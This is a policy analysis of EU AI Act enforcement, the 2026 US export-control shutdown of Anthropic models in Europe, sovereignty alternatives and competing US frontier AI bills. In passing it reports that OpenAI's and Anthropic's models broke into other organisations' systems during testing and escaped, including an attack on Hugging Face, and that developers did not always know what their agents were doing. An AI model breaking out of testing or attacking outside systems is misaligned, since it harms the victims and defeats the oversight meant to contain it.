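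A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but it must still obey the law and find its own way to prove that it does.

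The Commission could not penalise developers during the rules' first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Models already on sale in August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027, as Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes, but developers replace frontier models so quickly that the exemption probably protects few important ones. The Commission calls private talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks are not enough.

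### A fine at the ceiling

The largest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with turnover T, the ceiling is

max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with sales below €500 million.

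Suppose a developer sells €20 billion of services a year worldwide, a quarter of them in the EU. The largest possible fine would be €600 million, or 12 per cent of its annual EU sales. If half of its EU revenue goes on running the models, the company would lose about as much by leaving the EU for three months as by paying the fine. It would therefore do better to pay the fine and stay in the EU, unless it expected further fines or found the law's other requirements very expensive.

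A fine also lets European customers keep their service. In the invented example of a ministry with only one supplier, nobody believed the regulator's threat to suspend the model, because suspension would have hurt the state more than the fault did. The Commission avoids this problem when it fines a developer, but would face it if it wanted to recall the model.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies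 that had not published summaries of their training material and had not taken part in the informal talks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, which makes it harder to argue that the Commission is pursuing only American companies.

By October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The Commission asked both companies about these incidents that month and sent more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still did not know how many there had been or which had affected Europe. A reporting duty also can't do much about incidents that the developer hasn't noticed, and Virkkunen said the companies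 sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, and it has exemptions for research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, because a break-in harms the victim whether or not the model was on sale. But it also means that the Commission can act only after an escape. Sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If the courts accepted that, the Commission could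 question a developer about its precautions before anything went wrong.

Those sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

#### The parts that the EU postponed

In July 2026, days before the Commission's new powers began, the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These rules cover particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

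Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission had linked the delay to unfinished technical standards, which companies need in order to know how to comply. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* attributes the softening to worries about Europe's competitiveness. Both reasons may be genuine, since complying with a rule that nobody has fully specified puts a company at a disadvantage.

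The delay is poor evidence that Europe was lenient with its foreign suppliers. It did not change the powers over general-purpose models, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT would be an example.

### The June shutdown in Europe

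When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with the US export control order, European companies lost access whether they had bought the models from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the order bound the company that supplied the models, so the cloud platforms could not restore access. Some businesses had built the models into their daily operations, and their work stopped mid-task.

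The Commission spent the weekend assessing the practical consequences. It accepted that advanced models might call for emergency measures but said that these "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Americans had also lost both models, so this complaint did not quite apply to the shutdown itself. It applied better from 26 June, when the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US institutions. A French government advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch", according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

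Fried also explains that officials in Washington see frontier models much as they see advanced chips, as a technology that rivals could copy or turn against the United States. On that view, a government that discovers a dangerous fault in a model should limit who can use it, even if doing so disadvantages its allies. A European government with its own frontier developer might well do the same, but its allies would still need to know what to do right after it restricted access.

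Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such an order differs from ordinary supplier problems because it takes effect faster than any agency can procure a replacement. The dates support them. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, while the Pentagon took nearly seven months to make ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil after announcing it. An agency that started looking for a replacement on 13 June would probably have had Fable back before it could sign a contract. Agencies therefore need a replacement in place, with security approval, before an order comes.

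Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that a producing country can restore access selectively and ask for something in return, and that attackers may keep their access to similar models while defenders lose theirs. They acknowledge that they are generalising from one case that may be an exception, since Anthropic's customers got the models back within weeks and American developers want foreign revenue. But they argue that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have shown that it works. The White House's later request to delay British testers' access gives this argument some support, though it was only a request and a temporary one.

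European users had no way to demand reasons for the order. The Commerce Department did not owe them a hearing, their contracts usually gave them no remedy, and the Commission could only ask for an explanation. Members of Congress, by contrast, were able to question the head of the bureau that issued the order.

### Access to Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in April, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September.

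In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen to ask for access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission its own new model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, led the talks for OpenAI, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of the month to see Anthropic.

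Anthropic offered ENISA access in June, and the two sides then negotiated over security for three months. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that the talks covered how much of the EU's systems Anthropic would be able to see. ENISA had good reason to be careful, because a model that searches a government network for weaknesses produces a list that any foreign intelligence service would want. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* also cites an unnamed source close to the matter on the need to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. So Anthropic may not have been solely responsible for the delay, and the export control order also came during the negotiations.

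On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received within about a week of release.

Britain had no such law but tested both companies' models before the EU did, partly because its institute already had years of experience. The Commission's powers also began only in August, too late to help it in the spring. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had told Parliament access would become mandatory "where necessary" from that month. It is unclear whether this made Anthropic move faster, and the Commission credited "constructive collaboration".

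The new powers may not be much use for ENISA's purpose. The AI Office can require a developer to provide a model for evaluation, but ENISA also wanted to use Mythos to protect European networks. The right to inspect a model does not oblige its developer to supply it for that use, so the EU still has to negotiate as a customer.

### Alternatives to American suppliers

The Commission proposed in June to favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told a French journal that choosing suppliers for political reasons can weaken an army while giving it only the appearance of sovereignty. Palantir would lose business under such a policy, but a government still has to consider how much capability it would give up.

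#### Mistral

The main European candidate is Mistral, a French developer. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its forces use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. A letter from Washington like the one Anthropic received could not stop Mistral from serving the French army.

Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, reports that Mistral's chatbot has a solid share of the French market, but he doubts that such companies can match the scale of the American and Chinese developers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index whose top fifty models all come from the United States or China. This gap may hardly matter for drafting documents or summarising reports, but a weaker model may not be good enough for finding flaws in software before an attacker does. France would also have less choice if it came to depend on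 Mistral, because there is no obvious second French supplier. The Commission would then have to regulate a company that Europe very much wants to succeed.

#### Open-weight models

A government that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, and nobody can switch it off from abroad. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. British and American government testers then tested its hacking ability, and the table shows some of the results.

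| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a program, out of 41 recent flaws in one browser component | 0 | about 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less out of those models. Even so, a government that fell back on Kimi K3 would have had a noticeably weaker tool for cybersecurity, though it could still have used the model for much other work.

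The model is free to download, but running it costs money. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running such models would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is cheap compared with training a frontier model. However, users can remove an open model's safeguards, and China could withhold its next generation of models. The US government was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a website or a hosting company.

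A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own isolated computers does not give the developer its data, as it would by sending requests to the developer's servers in China. The ministry still has to check the model for hidden faults, which is difficult with any model.

#### Gigafactories

The EU also plans to build four or five large computing centres, which it calls gigafactories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. They are part of a programme that aims to raise €200 billion for AI. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski give for a single American site, Colossus 2.

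European developers and researchers would benefit from the extra computing power. But the chips will be imported, so the EU would still depend on foreign suppliers, and electricity for European industry costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. The buildings will also take years to finish. They might eventually help a company like Mistral catch up, but they would not help the EU respond to an order that takes effect at short notice.

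#### Continuity terms

A government could instead ask its American suppliers for better contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend terms covering notice and help with moving to another supplier, which would be useful if a developer went bankrupt or discontinued a model. In June, such terms might at best have got a customer some money back, because Anthropic had only hours to comply and no contract with a European customer could have allowed it to disobey the Commerce Department.

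Hosting the model in Europe would not have helped either. Amazon offers a cloud service located entirely in Europe, with European staff and a European board, but the order applied to Anthropic, which would have had to withdraw its models from that service too.

Only the American government can promise not to issue another such order. Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments had been American allies for decades.

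#### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has tried to secure its supply by moving closer to Washington. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has agreed with the United States to build a very large data-centre campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The arrangement gives it advanced chips and American goodwill, but also gives Washington more ways to put pressure on it.

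The EU could seek a similar bargain and has much more to offer, since it is one of the world's largest markets. Washington might well ask for gentler treatment of American technology companies in exchange.

### Does dependence weaken enforcement?

The Commission faces US pressure over fines on American companies. When it announced a fine of €890 million for Google in July 2026 under a different law, on competition in digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar reaction. The US government could respond with tariffs or delay European access to the next model, which it has shown it can do.

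European officials also have their own reasons to be lenient. ENISA needs Mythos, and so do the companies that run Europe's power grids and banks. If the Commission recalled a model, it would do to its own citizens what the Commerce Department did in June. That makes the recall power hard to use except against a model that customers could easily replace, or one so dangerous that Europe would be better off without it.

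Nothing public shows that the Commission has spared a developer for these reasons. It fined Google despite knowing how Trump would react. It used its powers over AI models within about three weeks of getting them, and it appears to be preparing cases against two of the companies whose models Europe most wants. A shortage of staff can also explain its caution so far. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but whether it gets them depends on the 2027 budget.

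A small office will have to rely on the developers to explain their own models. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". If the Commission opens formal proceedings in January, it will do so near the end of that period.

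Access to the European market gives the EU strong leverage over a developer. In the example above, a company with €5 billion in European sales would be unlikely to leave over a fine of €600 million. Frontier models cost so much to develop that few companies could afford to give up a market of that size, especially when competitors would take their customers. Froman, a former US trade representative, suggests that American companies may come to prefer international rules to dozens of conflicting national ones.

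The market does much less to protect Europe from the US government. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its European customers in June, but it cut them off within hours because it was legally required to. American officials don't lose the revenue, although they may hear about it from companies that do. The Commission can therefore be fairly confident that a developer will answer its questions and even pay a fine, but it can't ensure that the US government will let the same developer supply Europe the following week.

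This may be why European ministers have started to look beyond their own law. In early December 2026, several of them called for an international agreement on keeping AI under control, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary has proposed having independent evaluators work inside frontier developers' laboratories. Most of those laboratories are in the United States and China, so the proposal would need the consent of the two governments that Europe is trying to depend on less.

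## Bills to set the US government's powers in law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The US government's power over the developers that Britain and Europe depend on still comes from export controls, purchasing rules, and from testing agreements that the companies can in theory leave. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for a statute, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth.

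### The four proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It grew out of a 269-page draft that also covered subjects such as teacher training and the workforce, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that did not have Obernolte as a formal sponsor. She had not released the full text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

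Also on 19 November, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Anthropic had been showing its own bill to members of Congress in confidence until Politico published it on 16 October.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional proposals. The table combines that comparison with the sponsors' statements, PolicyRisk's summary of FRONTIER's time limits, and The Next Web's report on Anthropic's draft. The entries on FRONTIER's emergency orders and court review describe the July version.

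| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations with a government licence | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators who need no licence |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary | A court, if the government asks |
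| On what standard | "Imminent catastrophic risk"; no binding federal safety standards | The regulator's evaluations | Federal safety standards; in an emergency, "serious and immediate danger" | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| How fast | Quickly, by a provisional order that lapses after about 45 days; a final order lasts up to 90 days and is renewable | Before release, by withholding approval | By emergency order almost as soon as the bill is law; most other powers start after 18 months | When a judge agrees |
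| Who can review it | A court in Washington, after a hearing; Congress receives reports | Courts can ordinarily review an agency's refusal | The sponsors promise "due process" | The judge decides before the government can act |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

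### Permission, standards and review

Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim sees this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A developer refused a licence would at least have a decision to challenge, whereas OpenAI waited for a "green light" on GPT-5.6 that the White House then denied giving.

FRONTIER would leave a developer free to release a model unless the government ordered it to stop. If officials are slow, the public gets a model that nobody has finished checking, whereas under a licensing law the developer has to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with a framework that OpenAI proposed. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have had to evaluate each new model, but it could not have blocked one, and the developer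 could have gone ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A post on the forum LessWrong makes a related complaint about the July version of FRONTIER in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

SAFE would require the government to write the standards that a model must meet. Such standards would have helped Anthropic in June. FRONTIER would instead require developers to write their own plans for managing severe risks and submit to outside review. An auditor can check whether a company followed its plan, but the company can write a weak plan that is easy to follow.

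SAFE is also the only one of the three congressional bills that directly addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. Under the bill, CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

But most of SAFE would take 18 months to start. If frontier models' cyber capabilities keep doubling every four months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in April, they would grow more than twentyfold in that time. The estimate may not hold for that long, but standards written today would probably be out of date by then.

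Anthropic's draft gives a developer the most protection, because the government would have to persuade a judge before acting. With the evidence it had on 12 June, the Commerce Department would probably have struggled to show that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so a court hearing need not take too long. Proving the case is the harder problem, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own model.

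The July version of the FRONTIER bill allowed the government to issue an order before the developer could contest it. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition against the Pentagon, so a developer's best protection under the bill might be an order's expiry date, which the June export control order lacked.

A new emergency power would not automatically remove the old ones. Unless Congress made the new procedure exclusive, a commerce secretary could avoid its conditions by sending another is-informed letter.

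### An invented case: a faulty model in military use

Suppose that on 1 March testers find a way to make a popular AI model carry out attacks on power grids. The public uses the model through the developer's cloud service, and the military has a copy on its own classified systems.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary would have to decide whether this was an imminent catastrophic risk. If so, the secretary could stop the model that day with a provisional order, which would lapse around 15 April. A final order starting then could last until about 14 July, and the secretary could renew it. If the secretary considered the fault serious but not catastrophic, the emergency power would not apply, and the developer could keep selling the model while it worked on a fix.

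Under SAFE, government evaluators inside the company might have found the fault earlier. The commerce secretary could stop the model if it posed a serious and immediate danger. Once the rest of the law was in force, the secretary could also block the release of the next version until it met the federal standards, even if the fault was not an emergency.

Both bills would let the commerce secretary decide, rather than the agency using the model. The Pentagon would surely give its views anyway. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general on AT&T's behalf in 1953 without needing a statute, and the defense and commerce secretaries both answer to the president. It would be better to put the consultation on record. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would at least require the Homeland Security Department to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering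 a shutdown.

An order to the developer to shut down a model might not reach the military's copy. If the developer could not shut that copy down, as Anthropic could not with Claude, the Pentagon could keep using it after the public had lost access. If the model ran in the developer's cloud, as OpenAI's does, the military would lose it along with everyone else. Whether the military kept the model would then depend more on where it ran than on how dangerous it was judged to be. Congress could avoid this by making the order bind federal users too, and by requiring any agency that wanted an exemption to explain why to a committee.

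Because of the time limits, Pentagon officials might also reasonably decide to wait for the order to expire instead of paying to switch. The two orders together would last 135 days without a renewal, while the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude.

### State law

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier developers' safety plans, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The June draft that led to FRONTIER would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The July bill narrowed the ban to new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

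Supporters of the July bill wanted one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters praised its "clear, uniform" standards in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill limited states and gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI opposed the June draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower limits on states and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

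The revision moved towards Bullock's position on state law, but Trahan lost her Republican co-sponsor as a result, at least for now. Obernolte has long wanted federal rules to replace state ones, and Hashim reports that he and Trahan are still talking. Of the three congressional bills, only SAFE currently has a Republican sponsor, and Maloy specifically welcomed that it leaves Utah room to set its own safeguards.

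California may soon use that room. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order a dangerous model shut down immediately and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer could then satisfy the Commerce Department and still receive a shutdown order from California. If the military relied on the model, a court would probably have to decide whether a state can interrupt a federal agency's supply.

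### The defence bill and military contracts

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so members often try to attach other measures to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to a push for stricter chip export controls in this year's bill. Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks filed an amendment called "Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and AI Security Rists". Its text on GovInfo begins by defining antitrust law, which suggests that the senators want competing companies to be able to share warnings without fear of being accused of collusion. The Senate had not adopted the amendment when it was printed, and a filed amendment may never get a vote.

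These measures concern foreign threats, so they would not settle when the Pentagon may call an American company a supply chain risk, the question that divided the courts in Anthropic's case. Congress could settle it by amending section 4713 to refer to "an adversary", as section 3252 does. The Pentagon could then no longer use section 4713 against a company merely for training a model to refuse certain tasks. Congress could still let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using a product it considers unreliable in defence work, without declaring the company a security risk.

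Schiff has also proposed a law on the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* reports that his Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, introduced in June, would set limits and oversight for AI in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The bill would narrow what every "any lawful use" term allows, because a use that Congress had forbidden would no longer be lawful. The same limits would apply to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, whatever each developer had negotiated. The bill would also address the Pentagon's complaint about private companies setting military policy, since elected legislators would set it.

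### The developers' part in the law

President Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On Stigler's view, they probably expected milder regulation. The developers may also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and their proposals should be judged on their contents.

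OpenAI backs the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Such a body could afford to hire engineers whom the government can't, but its members would be the same companies it was supposed to discipline.

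Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than FRONTIER, mainly because of the unlicensed evaluators and the need to prove an imminent catastrophe in court. They also disliked the part that would override state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Six weeks later Dario Amodei published a considerably stricter outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements:

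- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work in each company with access much like an employee's.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

This outline is much closer to SAFE than to Anthropic's October draft, though the eventual wording of the blocking power could make it stronger or weaker than it sounds. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI altogether, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

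Developers and investors can also try to influence who writes the law. In Transformer's series on the 2028 election, Irwin expects AI campaign money to far exceed the midterm total. Legislators who depend on that money may hold back for the same reasons as regulators who depend on the product, though large donors who want different laws can also offset each other's influence.

### The case against licensing

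A licence can protect the companies that already have one from new competitors. Large developers already have lawyers, safety staff and long experience of government testing, while a newcomer would have to pay for the staff and the testing before earning anything. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in September about regulatory capture and "regulatory moats" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

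Obernolte replies that FRONTIER ties its duties to large research spending, so small companies are exempt. The AI Kill Switch Act goes further by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and it covers an operator that sells access to such a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds protect start-ups, but a company about to challenge OpenAI would cross them just as it became a serious competitor. FRONTIER's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless someone raises it.

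Congress can't entirely avoid burdening new companies, because their models can be as dangerous as those from established ones. But it can reduce the burden by publishing the standard, setting deadlines for the regulator and paying for the tests. Informal approval is worse for new companies than a process set in law, since they have no senior contacts at the White House.

Licensing could go much further than these bills. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. It would also limit large firms by preventing any one company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But a developer that needed a vote in Congress to stay in business would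 have a strong reason to court politicians.

#### Free speech

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the June draft's implications for free expression needed closer study. If training a model counts as speech, a law that requires approval before release resembles a licence to publish, which American courts view with great suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft comes closest to that procedure, and MONITOR's approval requirement looks the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

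The government's best reply is that it would be regulating what a model can do, such as break into a hospital's network, and not the opinions it expresses. This argument works well for hacking and for SAFE's rules on human oversight of research, but less well for a model's answers about chemistry or biology, which are words even when they are dangerous. A law that named specific dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend than one that let officials reject a model for being generally unsafe, and certainly easier than a rule about a model's ideological neutrality, like the one the Pentagon already puts in its contracts.

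#### Political control

Three of the proposals would give new power to the Commerce Department, whose secretary switched off Fable after considering it for about a day. A president who wanted to favour one developer could try to do so through licences as easily as through telephone calls.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept the danger of presidential control but see it as a reason to legislate. They cite legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart would create a new expert agency, and they argue that laws covering only a few frontier developers would not address older problems such as data collection and market concentration. An agency with its own leadership would be harder for a president to direct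 than a Commerce Department office, but it would take longer to set up.

When an official exceeds the powers set by a statute, a developer can cite the statute to challenge the action. Statutory limits did not stop the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, but they allowed Judge Lin to strike down the orders that no law supported.

### The votes

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trump still opposes anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, that would take 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

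This gives Republicans such as Maloy and Obernolte more influence than would be expected from their party's numbers, and it makes state law a likely subject of bargaining. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Ted Lieu, the House Democrats' incoming caucus chair, wants his AI Kill Switch Act passed before then, but it covers only incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which became public two days before he introduced the bill.

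The administration has continued to act without Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.
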